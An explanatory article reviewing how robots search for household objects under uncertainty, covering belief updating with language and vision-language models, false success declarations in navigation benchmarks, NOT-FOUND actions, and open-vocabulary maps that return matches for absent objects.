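The robot should try the counter first, even though the milk is more likely to be on the table. If it finds no milk in either place, the probability that the milk is in the fridge is 0.25, and the remaining possibilities total 0.75. At that point, asking somebody probably makes more sense than searching the kitchen again.

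In Paudel and colleagues' system, a language model supplies only P, and ordinary software does the rest. In 150 simulated homes, this performed up to 11.8% better than asking the language model directly where to search next. The search was easier than it would be in a real kitchen, because the robot knew where all the furniture was and saw the contents of each container on arrival, and the target was always somewhere in the home.

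Kim and colleagues build the belief into planning by giving each look a penalty of 1 divided by the probability that the object is there. The penalty for looking in the fridge would be about 1.7 at the start and 7.7 after the failed look, while the penalty for checking the counter would fall from 10 to 4.6. A planner that minimises the total penalty then looks elsewhere without a special rule. Their robot also revises its belief when it sees related objects, unless a language model classifies objects of that kind, such as light switches, as usually spread around the home. Compared with a version without common-sense knowledge, the system cut planning and execution time by 62.7% in simulation and 72.6% on a real robot. However, the simulated homes had objects in common-sense places, which favours a planner that expects them there.

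### From a picture to a belief

The numbers in the milk example are invented, and a robot has to get its own from somewhere. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, take them from a VLM. Their system, RoVLaP (Robust Vision-Language Planning), has a list of facts that matter to the task, such as whether a cabinet is open or whether the robot is holding a book. It puts a question about each fact to the VLM, which can answer yes, no or unknown, and reads off the probability that the VLM assigned to each answer. If "unknown" has the highest probability, RoVLaP records 0.5 for that fact. Otherwise it records

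p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

It then combines p with its earlier belief by adding their log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. If the belief starts at 0.5, one reading of 0.8 raises it to 0.8, and a second reading of 0.8 raises it to 0.94. A reading of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

RoVLaP combines these separate beliefs into a probability for each complete state of the world and discards states that the rules of the task make impossible. It then collects the most probable states until their combined probability passes a chosen threshold, and looks for a single plan that would work from all of them, which is called conformant planning.

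In one task, the robot had to move a bowl from a closed cabinet to the sink. A VLM that wrote plans directly sent the robot to the bowl without opening the cabinet, so the robot could not pick up the bowl. RoVLaP's plan had the robot open the cabinet first, which is necessary if the bowl is inside and harmless if it isn't. In another task, the robot had to put a book on a shelf. A radio was visible behind its gripper, and the VLM wrongly judged that the robot was already holding the book. RoVLaP's plan had the robot try to place the book on the shelf in case it was already holding it, then fetch the book and place it there.

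Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on ViPlan-HH, a set of simulated household tasks. The original benchmark filled in facts about objects out of view from the simulator's records, so a planner received the bowl's true location without opening anything. They removed this information and compared RoVLaP with two other ways of using the same model, GPT-4.1. In one, the VLM writes the plan itself. In the other, the VLM judges each fact true or false, and a conventional planner treats its answers as certain. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

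| Tasks | VLM writes the plan | VLM judges facts true or false | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0 | 40.0 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 7.1 | 21.4 | 57.1 |
| Hard | 33.3 | 0.0 | 66.7 |

These differences are large, but the percentages could come from as few as 15, 14 and 9 trials per row. The researchers also left out the benchmark's task types on which the conformant planning software sometimes ran without returning an answer. They excluded these tasks for all three methods, regardless of the results, but a household robot would still face them.

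It is also unclear how much of RoVLaP's advantage comes from planning for several possibilities at the start. On medium and hard tasks, its first plan was valid as often as that of the true-or-false method (50.0% and 22.2%). Most of its lead on those tasks probably came from updating its belief and replanning afterwards.

RoVLaP doesn't choose actions, such as opening the cabinet, for the information they would provide, which Azran and colleagues leave to future work. Its plans have no branches, so they can't include an instruction to try the drawer if the cabinet is empty. If the bowl might be in either of two cabinets, the plan would have to open both. Each task also comes with a list of its objects, and the facts describe only their locations and states, so RoVLaP can represent doubt about whether the bowl is in the cabinet but not about whether there is a bowl.

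### Moving to get a better view

When an image doesn't show what a robot needs to know, the robot can often find out by moving its camera, which roboticists call active perception. Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, use it to handle surprises while a plan is running, such as a half-open door or a piece of lemon that has fallen off the plate.

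The VAP-TAMP system checks the conditions for each action before the robot acts and the expected results afterwards. For each condition, it queries a VLM with five wordings of the same question and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree, it also uses the VLM to check whether the view is good enough to judge. If they disagree, or the view is poor, the robot moves in a direction chosen by the VLM, such as left or closer, and the system repeats the questions. When a condition is false, the system corrects its record of the scene and makes a new plan.

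In 100 trials with a real mobile robot, 72 of which included at least one surprise, VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the tasks. OK-Robot, which used a VLM to handle surprises but didn't move for a better view, completed 76%. COWP, which planned tasks but not movements, completed 69%. The systems also differ in other ways, so moving for a better view may account for only part of the gap.

Moving the camera can reveal a cup behind a cereal box, but a robot has to open the fridge to see whether there is milk inside. VAP-TAMP's VLM can suggest only new camera positions, and VAP-TAMP lists physically changing the scene to see more as future work. After a fixed number of views, the system accepts the latest majority answer even if the VLM has just rated the view inadequate, so an unresolved guess can go into the plan as a fact.

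### Overconfident guesses

The robot needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that things given a 60% chance turn out to be true about 60% of the time. If a language model puts the probability that an object is in the fridge at 0.95 when it should be 0.6, the probability is still 0.66 after the robot looks there and doesn't find it. The robot then searches the fridge again instead of trying the counter 2 metres away.

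To get starting probabilities, Kim and colleagues ask GPT-4o multiple-choice questions, such as whether a toaster is in the kitchen, bathroom, living room or garage, and convert the model's scores for the answer letters into probabilities. These measure how likely the model is to write each letter, which may not match how often people keep toasters in each room.

A robot's experience of a particular home can correct a general guess. *Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (2026) describes a planner that stores users' habits, such as always putting a coffee cup on the study table, and passes them to the language model. This information helps only after the robot has spent some time in the home.

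Repeated looks can also create false confidence. RoVLaP counts every reading in full, so three mistaken readings of 0.8 produce a belief of 0.98. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that the VLM favours the correct answer by some fixed margin every time. Pandey and colleagues' VLM, which kept giving the same wrong names to furniture, would not meet that condition. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of repeated observations of the same object, which slows this build-up but doesn't stop it.

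### No probability for "absent"

Suppose the designer of the milk robot had assumed that there is always milk and divided all the probability among the fridge, the counter and the dining table. The robot searches all three and finds no milk. It never overlooks milk on the counter or the table, so it rules them out and assigns probability 1 to the fridge, even though it has already searched there. In the original example, which kept 0.18 for other possibilities, the probability for the fridge ended at 0.25.

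In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice question, the probabilities for the rooms add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "not in this home". In Paudel and colleagues' system, a robot looking for something absent would search every container. Both designs are reasonable if the object is certain to be in the home, but people also ask for things that have run out.

Koh and colleagues do reserve some probability for the target being absent. Their robot arm looks for an object that may be inside or outside a container. If the arm has detected some objects at the start, it assigns a probability of 0.33 to the target being present but not yet seen, and 0.19 to it being absent. It can also decline to grasp anything. In five simulated trials with no target, it correctly declined every time, but when the researchers removed the option to decline, it failed all five.

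But a separate entry for absence is not enough. In this system, unlike in the milk example, a failed look doesn't make it more likely that the target is absent rather than still hidden. The model has no observation for "nothing found", and it gives seeing a wrong object the same probability in both cases. Only finding a new object changes their relative probability. The robot may therefore decline because it has run out of permitted looks, without much evidence that the target is missing. In five trials with a physical arm, the researchers made the control software report that a camera movement had failed. The robot declined every time, although the target was there.

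### Plans without a looking step

A planner can make good guesses about what is in a closed container and still never check them, because its plans include no step for doing so. Tanaka, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models*, tested this in a simulated kitchen where every door was closed. The chicken was in the fridge, and the salt and pepper were on opposite sides of a cabinet. When told only to "make chicken soup", a planner using GPT-5.5 completed the full recipe in 15% of 20 runs. It usually left out the seasoning. When the prompt also told it to explore, it completed the recipe in 55% of runs.

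The researchers' own method, EAFG (Evidence Acquisition and Feasibility Gating), completed 95%. Before it plans the meal, the VLM lists places to inspect and the robot opens them. The VLM then uses the pictures to decide whether to start planning, look further or stop. At this stage, the robot may open doors and pick things up, but it may not cook, heat or sprinkle anything. This limit is sensible because the robot can undo opening a cupboard on a wrong guess, but it can't undo salting the soup.

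The scoring was harsh on the simpler planner, since the person never asked for salt or pepper. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, EAFG completed only 35% of the runs. The robot usually opened the left side of the cabinet first, and after finding the salt there, it sometimes didn't check the right side, where the pepper was.

Tanaka and colleagues also asked for soup with a carrot when there was no carrot. With GPT-5.5, the planner that was told to explore and to stop if necessary checked every possible place and then stopped in 15% of runs. It attempted a step involving the carrot about five times per run on average. EAFG stopped correctly in 95% of runs and never attempted such a step. The task was easier than a real search because the simulator identified every visible object correctly and there were only four places to check. In a real home, a robot will often have to stop before it has opened every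 cupboard, and its detector may mistake a parsnip for a carrot.

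## Why do robots report finding a target that is absent?

In object-goal navigation, a typical simulated robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Stopping ends the search and counts as a claim that the target is close by. If a robot sent to find a dishwasher stops beside an oven, it has falsely reported finding its target, an error called a false success declaration. Chua and colleagues' robot made this error twice while looking for a microwave.

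The robot usually has no way to answer "it is not here". Every home in the standard tests contains the target, so that answer could never earn a point. A wrong stop scores zero, the same as running out of time, so a robot near its limit of 500 steps loses nothing by stopping at a doubtful object. *Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022) makes use of this. Its robot double-checks any candidate detected in the first 200 steps, but after that it stops at whatever candidate it reaches, because little time remains to search elsewhere. This is sensible under the scoring rule, but in a home without the target, one mistaken detection late in the search would be enough to produce a false report.

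### How one bad frame ends a search

The robot runs an object detector on each camera image. If it stops at anything the detector labels as the target, a single mistake can end the search. Suppose the detector reports a dishwasher in 1% of frames that don't contain one. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 300 frames would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Luo and colleagues similarly argue that even 90% accuracy per frame is too low, because a robot that needs 100 steps to reach its target fails if it makes a false detection in any of the first 99.

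Real errors are correlated, because successive frames show nearly the same view. A steel oven door that looks like a dishwasher in one frame will probably look like one in the next few. If false alarms always came in runs of ten frames, 300 frames would amount to about 30 separate views, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. But the remaining false alarms would be harder to catch, because each would appear in ten frames in a row.

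An absent target gives the detector more chances to make a mistake, because the robot can't end the search by finding it. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches for objects that were present averaged 205 steps. A search for a missing object would continue to the 500-step limit unless the robot ran out of places to look. With one frame per step and runs of ten frames, the chance of a false alarm would rise from about 18% over 200 frames to about 40% over 500. So tests in which the target is always present probably understate how often a robot would report finding something that isn't there.

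### How often robots stop at the wrong object

*Decide Before You Move* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traced how each of 600 simulated searches ended. The paper's system, PreNav, plans a route past the furniture where the target is most likely to be, and the robot follows the route until its detector reports the target. The targets were chairs, ovens, potted plants, refrigerators, televisions and vases.

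The robot succeeded in 422 searches. In 115 searches, it detected the wrong target, usually by placing the target more than a metre from any real instance of it. In 72 of these, it falsely declared that it had found the target by stopping at the wrong object. These false declarations make up 12% of all searches and 40% of the failures. The robot failed to detect any target in only 30 searches. When the simulator supplied object labels in place of the detector's, success rose from 70.3% to 82.5%.

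Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in two earlier robots, the 2020 and 2021 winners of a navigation challenge. False detections caused 47.7% of the 2020 winner's failures and 35.3% of the 2021 winner's, while overlooking a target in view caused only 2.7% and 6.3%. The 2021 winner made hardly any false detections when it was given true labels.

Newer detectors have not removed the problem. Feng and colleagues also tried SAM 3, a recent open-vocabulary detector that looks for whatever object a text phrase names. Compared with an older detector that recognises a fixed set of objects, SAM 3 raised the success rate for refrigerators from 41% to 71% but lowered it for potted plants from 80% to 54%.

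### Waiting for more sightings

The simplest remedy is to raise the confidence score a detection needs before the robot accepts it as the target. Feng and colleagues did not set out to test this, but they used a confidence threshold of 0.3 in one set of experiments and 0.7 in another. With the same six kinds of target and the same information about furniture, the robot succeeded 59.5% of the time at the lower threshold and 64.3% at the higher one. A higher threshold also makes the robot miss more real targets, which limits how far it can be raised.

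Combining several frames costs little more, since the robot already has the images. The robot built by Luo and colleagues drives up to a candidate and then consults four numbers stored for that spot on its map:

- the number of frames in which the spot was in view
- the detector's total confidence that the target was there
- its highest confidence that the target was there
- its highest confidence that some other object was there

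In one example, the robot recognised a sofa correctly in three frames but mistook it for a bed in the fourth. A robot that relies only on the latest frame would stop there, but the stored numbers are a reason to doubt the fourth frame. If a simple classifier rejects the candidate, the robot ignores that spot for the rest of the search.

Average success across 15 kinds of object was only slightly higher with the check (37%) than without it (35%), and each figure had a margin of error of three points. Success rose from 35% to 43% for toilets and from 44% to 51% for beds, but fell from 56% to 46% for cushions. Luo and colleagues trained the classifier on data from validation episodes, which may have inflated these results. On the challenge's separate test set, success rose from 22.2% to 23.7%. Even with the check, false detections caused 45.1% of the robot's failures.

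*SOR-Nav* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule. The robot needs at least three supporting observations of a candidate and no more than five consecutive misses. It then turns its camera towards the object and looks again before it stops. If it can't confirm the target, it resumes searching.

In 1,000 simulated searches, the robot succeeded 87.6% of the time, and all 124 failures came from running out of steps or time, not from false declarations. However, the simulator supplied the object labels, so there were few mistakes for the three-observation rule to catch. Ji and colleagues also kept the rule in every version they compared, so they did not measure its contribution. When they ran the system on a physical robot with an ordinary image-recognition model, it found a television, a trash can and a signboard in turn, but all three were present, so the trial did not test how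 the robot handles an absent target. That robot's control software updates once a second, so looking at the wrong object for a few seconds could supply the three observations.

### Asking a second model

A robot can also check the doubtful image with a VLM. In *ReMemNav* (Wu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a VLM receives six views covering the robot's surroundings at each decision, chooses a direction and reports whether the target is visible. If it reports that the target is visible, the system queries it again with only the relevant view. The robot makes its final approach only if the second answer is also yes.

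This check had a much larger effect. With an open 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 56.2% with the check and 45.9% without it. In one search for a sofa, the robot without the check stopped at a chair, while the robot with it rejected the chair and later found a sofa. SPL, which rewards short routes, rose only from 21.0% to 21.8%. One likely reason is that many of the searches that succeeded because of the check included a detour to the wrong object. Each check took about 2.8 seconds, and the robot's decisions took 5.7 seconds on average.

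Requiring the model to answer yes to both questions can only reduce the number of targets it accepts, so the check must sometimes reject a real one. Wu and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but the gain of 10.3 points already includes any such losses. Because the same model answers both questions, it may repeat a mistake, as the VLM in Pandey and colleagues' study did with furniture.

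Lan and colleagues apply the check earlier, before a detection enters the robot's map. Their system merges all detections of the target category into one record and can't remove individual detections afterwards, so it first crops the image around each candidate and asks a VLM whether the object matches the category. Only accepted candidates enter the map used to decide whether the robot can stop. This takes a VLM call for every candidate detection, while the system in *ReMemNav* makes an extra call only when its VLM has already reported the target.

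The VLM rejected 16.7% of candidate detections. Lan and colleagues don't report how many of those rejections were correct, and they never ran the system without the check. An indirect comparison suggests that the check had little effect on success. Their robot is built on ASCENT, an earlier system that has no such check and a published success rate of 65.4%. A version of their robot that kept the check but used a simple score to choose distant places to explore reached 65.35%. The full system, which reasons about those choices, reached 68.75%. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

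A rejected candidate can also reappear in a later frame. Suppose the VLM correctly rejects an oven door 80% of the time and its answers are independent. After five attempts, the chance that it has accepted the oven door at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a single acceptance puts the oven in the map permanently. The robot in *Stubborn* avoids this by permanently ignoring rejected spots, but it then cannot recover a real target that it rejected by mistake.

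### Letting the robot answer "not found"

All of these checks were tested on targets that existed. *VLN-NF* tests absent targets by adding a NOT-FOUND action. Its instructions come in pairs that share a building, starting point and room, but one of the two names an object that isn't in the room. For example, a robot might have to go to the laundry room and turn off the exhaust fan, or go to the same room and sit on a stool that isn't there. The main test has 718 pairs in ten buildings that the robots did not see in training.

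The second instruction replaces the real target with a plausible object that is not on the room's list. If an open-vocabulary detector finds the replacement in any panoramic photograph of the room, the software picks another object. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%.

This procedure gives reliable labels, but it probably makes the test easier. If the detector mistakes a cabinet in the laundry room for a stool, the software discards "stool" and tries another object. The test therefore tends to leave out the lookalikes most likely to cause a false declaration. The procedure also establishes only that the object is missing from the named room, so the stool could be in another room.

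The main score is called REV-SPL (Reach–Explore–Verify SPL). For each search, it multiplies several factors, and the final score is the average over all N searches:

REV-SPL = (1/N) Σ Sʳ × Sᵈ × C × [ℓ / max(p, ℓ)] × min(1, p/ℓ)

Sʳ is 1 if the robot reaches the right room and 0 otherwise. Sᵈ is 1 if it correctly decides whether the object is there. C is the share of the room's annotated objects that came into view, p is the distance the robot travelled inside the room, and ℓ is the length of a reference search. If the instruction contains a landmark, as in "beside the chair", the reference search visits the viewpoints from which the original target was visible. Otherwise, it follows a path through the room that brings as many objects as possible into view.

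The last two factors together equal the shorter of p and ℓ divided by the longer. Suppose a robot reaches the laundry room, sees 80% of its objects and correctly reports that there is no stool. It scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 whether it travelled half or twice the reference distance. Penalizing a short search makes sense when the object is absent, because a robot shouldn't conclude this from the doorway, but it makes less sense when the object is present. A robot that sees the exhaust fan from the doorway and correctly stops there scores zero if the reference search is longer.

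### Reading the low scores

The researchers tested DUET, a navigation model trained on examples, and three systems steered by language models or VLMs: NavGPT, MapGPT and one based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also built ROAM (Room-Object Aware Movement), which uses a trained navigator to reach the room and then a language model to direct the search inside it. The language model is guided by image captions, detected objects and estimates of how much open floor lies in each direction. All figures except search length are percentages.

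| System | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Room's objects seen | Search length in room | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 14.2 | 1.5 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 22.0 | 5.6 |

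With GPT-3.5, ROAM reached the room and decided correctly in 37.6% of searches, but its REV-SPL was only 6.1%. Multiplying 37.6% by its average coverage of 82.1% gives about 31%, so most of the remaining drop to 6.1% must come from the length of its searches. NavGPT scored 1.0%, mainly because it seldom reached the room.

Dividing the second column of figures by the first gives a rough estimate of how often each system decided correctly once it was in the right room. ROAM with GPT-3.5 was correct about 64% of the time, DUET 63%, NavGPT 66%, Gemini 56% and MapGPT 47%. Half of the instructions name an absent object, so a robot that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time. ROAM's lead over DUET therefore comes mostly from reaching more rooms and searching them better, and very little from judging better whether the object was there.

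REV-SPL can also rank a more accurate robot below a less accurate one. ROAM made more correct decisions with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, but it travelled more than twice as far inside the room and scored lower overall. Someone who wants to know whether there is a stool in the laundry room might accept a longer search for a more accurate answer.

The published rates in *VLN-NF* combine instructions for present and absent objects, so they don't show how often any of these robots falsely reported success. A robot's recall is the share of present-object cases in which it correctly finds the object, and its specificity is the share of absent-object cases that it correctly rejects. A robot that decides correctly 64% of the time could have a recall of 90% and a specificity of 38%, in which case it would often claim to have found a missing stool. If those two figures were reversed, it would often overlook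 a real exhaust fan.

One misleading view could still make ROAM report an absent target, because it stops and declares the target found as soon as any view gives a detector confidence of 0.75 or more. A longer search makes ROAM more likely to find a target that is present, but also gives the detector more chances to mistake something else for an absent one.

### Giving up too early

Adding a NOT-FOUND action creates the opposite risk, that a robot will give up before it has searched properly. The object is absent in half of this test's cases, so giving up will often be correct by luck. NavGPT saw 59.1% of the room's objects on average and DUET saw 69.5%. A robot that has seen only two-thirds of the objects in a laundry room could easily have missed the stool.

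The researchers attribute premature NOT-FOUND answers partly to training by imitation. For an ordinary route, the end of the example shows the model where to stop. In a search, many routes through the room are reasonable, and nothing in the images shows when the robot has looked enough. The model can learn to imitate the final NOT-FOUND without learning what justified it.

ROAM also answered NOT-FOUND in some cases where the object was present. In 55.7% of these, the robot had failed to reach the right room. Errors in recognising the object caused 31.0%, and poor exploration caused 13.3%. A household robot should therefore report where it looked as well as what it failed to find. "I couldn't find the plate" is misleading if the robot searched the dining room and the plate was in the kitchen.

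A robot can also finish its planned search without having looked everywhere. In one of PreNav's 15 trials with a physical robot, the target was a four-legged robot standing on open floor away from furniture, and the searching robot could not see it from any stop on its route. If the searching robot had been able to answer NOT-FOUND at the end of the route, that answer would have been wrong.

The models in *VLN-NF* are several generations old, and newer ones are much better at getting to the right room. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models only a forward-facing camera and basic movement commands. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 91% of 100 object searches in one set of scanned homes. All the targets were present, so this result is only weak evidence of whether the model would notice a missing one.

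### When the robot is right and the score is wrong

Some declarations recorded as false are correct. A simulator counts a success only if somebody has labelled the object. If a home has two potted plants and only one is labelled, a robot that stops at the other has found a plant but fails the test.

Feng and colleagues found gaps in the labels by comparing two sets for the same scanned homes. The second set is used to decide whether a search succeeds. In one home, the first set has two bottles on a shelf, but the second has none. In another, the second set includes a clock, but the first has no category for clocks. A robot that took its labels from the first set failed all 57 searches for that clock, while one with an ordinary detector succeeded in 32. Feng and colleagues left bottles and clocks out of their main results, partly because of these gaps. But they judged all of PreNav's stops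 against the second set, so a few of the 72 stops counted as being at wrong objects may have been at real targets that nobody had labelled.

Zhou and colleagues estimated how much the scoring rules affect the results. The usual rule requires the robot to stop within a metre of a marked viewpoint near a labelled target. They also calculated a score that gives credit if the target is visible in the robot's final images. The table shows both scores, in per cent, for 100 searches in each of three sets of scanned homes.

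| Searcher | HM3D v1: usual | Visible | HM3D v2: usual | Visible | Matterport3D: usual | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 85 | 97 | 89 | 93 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81 | 94 | 91 | 95 | 66 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

In Matterport3D, the human tester failed 29 of 100 searches under the usual rule and 15 under the second. GPT-6 Astra's failures fell from 34 to 11. Missing labels explain only part of this difference, because a robot can also fail the usual rule by viewing a labelled object from the wrong side. The second rule may also be too lenient, because a sofa can be visible from the far end of a room. Even so, not every failed stop in Matterport3D should be treated as a hallucinated object.

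Missing labels matter even more in tests where the target is meant to be absent. Researchers need only one correctly labelled plant to test whether a robot can find a plant, but to test whether it can report that there is none, they need to be sure that nobody overlooked one anywhere in the search area. Otherwise, the test will penalise a robot that finds the overlooked plant and reward one that misses it. *VLN-NF* keeps this manageable by limiting each claim of absence to a single room. Extending the claim to a whole home would require checking every room and, for small objects, the inside of every cupboard.

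## Why do searchable maps return a match for objects that are not there?

A robot that works in the same building every day can record what it sees and where, then look up "dishwasher" in that record instead of searching the building again. An open-vocabulary map is a record like this that can be searched with any phrase, not only names from a fixed list. The usual lookup compares the phrase with everything on the map and returns whatever is most similar. If the building has no dishwasher, the lookup still returns the most similar object, and the robot drives to it.

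### From pictures to a ranked list

Liu, Orru and colleagues (2024), in *OK-Robot*, built such a map for a robot that fetches objects in homes. It works like this:

1. Somebody films the home with a phone that also records depth and the camera's position.
2. An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects in each frame, using a long list of common household names.
3. CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its description similar vectors, turns each detected object into a vector (a list of numbers).
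4. The software divides the home into 5-centimetre cubes and averages the vectors that fall in each cube, giving more weight to confident detections.
5. When a person asks for something, CLIP turns the phrase into a vector, and the robot goes to the cube whose vector matches it best.

The usual measure of a match is cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (|q| |v|)

Here q is the query's vector and v is a stored one. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. (OK-Robot uses only the top half of the fraction.)

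Suppose a kitchen has no dishwasher, and the query "dishwasher" scores 0.27 for the oven, 0.24 for a cupboard and 0.19 for the kettle. The robot goes to the oven. It would also go there if the scores were 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01, because a ranking only compares the scores with each other.

Requests that mention two objects have the same problem. For "the mug on the dishwasher", OK-Robot would take the ten best points for "mug" and the fifty best for "dishwasher", then choose the mug point closest to any dishwasher point. It would find fifty best points for "dishwasher" even if the mapped home had no dishwasher.

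### Why one cut-off does not suit every query

An obvious remedy is to require a minimum score. Linok, Zemskova and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bare Queries*, distinguish two kinds of map. Maps that store one vector per object return the closest object, while maps that store one per point or cube return everything above a threshold. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSplatGraph*, describe software that keeps the cubes scoring above a threshold, groups neighbouring cubes into objects and ranks the groups. If no cube passes the threshold, the software returns nothing.

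Choosing a cut-off is difficult because a real object can score lower than a false match. Suppose the kitchen does have a corkscrew, and it scores 0.22 for the query "corkscrew". A cut-off of 0.25 would reject the corkscrew and accept the oven as a match for "dishwasher". Lowering the cut-off to 0.20 would find the corkscrew but still accept the oven, and raising it to 0.30 would reject both.

Nguyen and colleagues also give each group a confidence score, based on how much evidence the robot has for it and how consistent its vectors are. This helps filter out badly observed objects, but an oven the robot has seen clearly from many angles would score well even when the query is "dishwasher".

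*Industrial ReMEmbR* (Yammine, Wahidi and colleagues, 2026) explains why fixed thresholds are unreliable in its memory system for warehouse robots. The system turns each short video clip into a single vector that also captures the background, colours and lighting, so any short phrase scores low and competing phrases score almost the same. To tell whether an aisle is blocked, the system compares each clip with a set of descriptions of a blocked aisle and a set describing a clear one, then chooses the closer set. Anything the two sets share, such as the aisle itself, cancels out.

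On 914 simulated images, this comparison had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on blocked and clear aisles) of 71.3%, compared with 65.3% for the best caption-based method and 50% for guessing. A household robot could similarly compare a region with both "oven" and "dishwasher". But it would need the right alternative name for every lookalike, and a kitchen without a dishwasher is harder to describe than a clear aisle.

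### What happened in real homes

The evidence from real homes is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported 171 attempts by a robot in ten New York homes to pick up an object and drop it somewhere else. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts in the homes as they were, and in 82.4% after the researchers had tidied up, reworded queries and left out objects that were especially hard to handle.

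Across all attempts before and after tidying, the most common cause of failure was retrieving the wrong object from the map (9.3%), followed by poor grasp positions (8.0%) and hardware trouble (7.5%). Navigation errors, which include wrong retrievals, fell from 15% to 12% after the first round of tidying and to 4% after the second.

The researchers chose the targets from what they found in each home, so the 9.3% doesn't cover any requests for missing objects.

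Small changes in wording could decide whether the map found an object. It failed on "grey eye glass box" but succeeded on "grey eyeglass box", and it found an orange soda can only when the query was "metallic golden beverage can". A poor match is therefore weak evidence that an object is absent, since the object may match well under another name.

OK-Robot's map also never changed after the first scan. If somebody had since removed the can, the map would still have returned its old position. There, the robot used another model to outline the object in a live image and choose a grasp, but the system had no step for detecting errors and returning to the search.

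### How surroundings get into an object's vector

A cupboard may match "dishwasher" partly because its vector describes more than the cupboard. How much more depends on the design of the map. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) describes VLMaps as an early design that lays language features over an existing 3D map. ConceptGraphs builds a scene graph by grouping detections into objects and recording relations between them. *Hierarchical Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs for Language-Grounded Robot Navigation* (Werby, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes HOV-SG, which adds rooms and floors, so a person can ask for the towel in the upstairs bathroom.

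HOV-SG deliberately includes the surroundings. For each region of an image, CLIP produces three vectors: one for the whole image (f_g), one for a rectangle around the region (f_l) and one for the region with its background removed (f_m). The software combines them using weights that add up to 1:

f = w_g f_g + w_l f_l + w_m f_m

Suppose the region is a cupboard door, and all the vectors have length 1. The query "dishwasher" scores 0.27 against the whole kitchen, 0.21 against the rectangle, which includes the edge of the sink, and 0.18 against the door alone. With equal weights, the combined vector scores 0.22 before rescaling, so including the door's surroundings has raised its score from 0.18 to 0.22.

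Including the surroundings can help identify objects, since Werby and colleagues found that the mixture did this better than less complete versions. A plain white door, for example, is easier to recognise when the kitchen is visible. HOV-SG also collects vectors from many views of each object and keeps one typical of the largest group. This removes occasional bad views, but not surroundings that appear in most views.

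ConceptGraphs can merge neighbouring objects. *OVIP-SG* (Hao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how ConceptGraphs decides whether a new detection belongs to an object already on the map. The overlap score it uses can reach 1 when a small object lies entirely inside the outline of a large one. A toaster on a shelf unit may then become part of the shelf unit and lose its own entry. The shelf unit's vector is an average in which every detection counts equally, so frequent detections of small objects can also pull it towards them.

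Hao and colleagues instead divide the volume that two outlines share by the total volume they cover. If the toaster's outline takes up 0.01 cubic metres inside a 1-cubic-metre shelf unit, the overlap score falls from 1 to 0.01. They also penalise merging objects with different labels. These changes raised the share of labelled area that the map identified correctly from 15.8% to 43.2% for the kinds of object that had been merged into furniture.

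### Memories made of captions

Some robots store sentences instead of a map of objects. In *ReMEmbR* (Anwar, Welsh and colleagues, 2024), a VLM captions every three seconds of video. Another model turns each caption into a vector, and a database stores both with the time and the robot's position. When a person asks for something, a language model searches the database by text, place or time and reads the captions returned. It can search up to three times before it answers. *RAVEN* (2026) describes a similar memory that returns a set number of entries closest to the query.

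Anwar and colleagues drove a robot around a large office for 25 minutes to build its memory. When they asked it to take them to the soda machine, it went to a water fountain that its VLM had captioned as a "silver machine". They attribute the error to the small captioning model. Paul and colleagues cite the case as a search for an absent object, but the original paper doesn't say whether the office had a soda machine. Either way, the system was designed to return an answer, and the vague caption was the closest match in its memory.

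Captions can also leave out details that someone later asks about. Yammine and colleagues cite the caption "a forklift in a warehouse", which omits whether the forklift is blocking the aisle. When they replaced the caption vectors with vectors made directly from the video, the share of relevant clips the search found rose from 22.9% to 29.7%. The video vectors help a robot find things missing from the captions, but the search still returns the closest clips even when none is relevant.

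### Checking the picture before answering

Paul and colleagues measured how often a robot's memory system correctly identified an object as absent. They used recordings of eight apartments, each with 100 to 1,000 images, from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans. They wrote 100 queries for each apartment, 70 for objects that were there and 30 for objects that were not. Some of the absent objects came from other ScanNet scenes, and the researchers thought up the rest.

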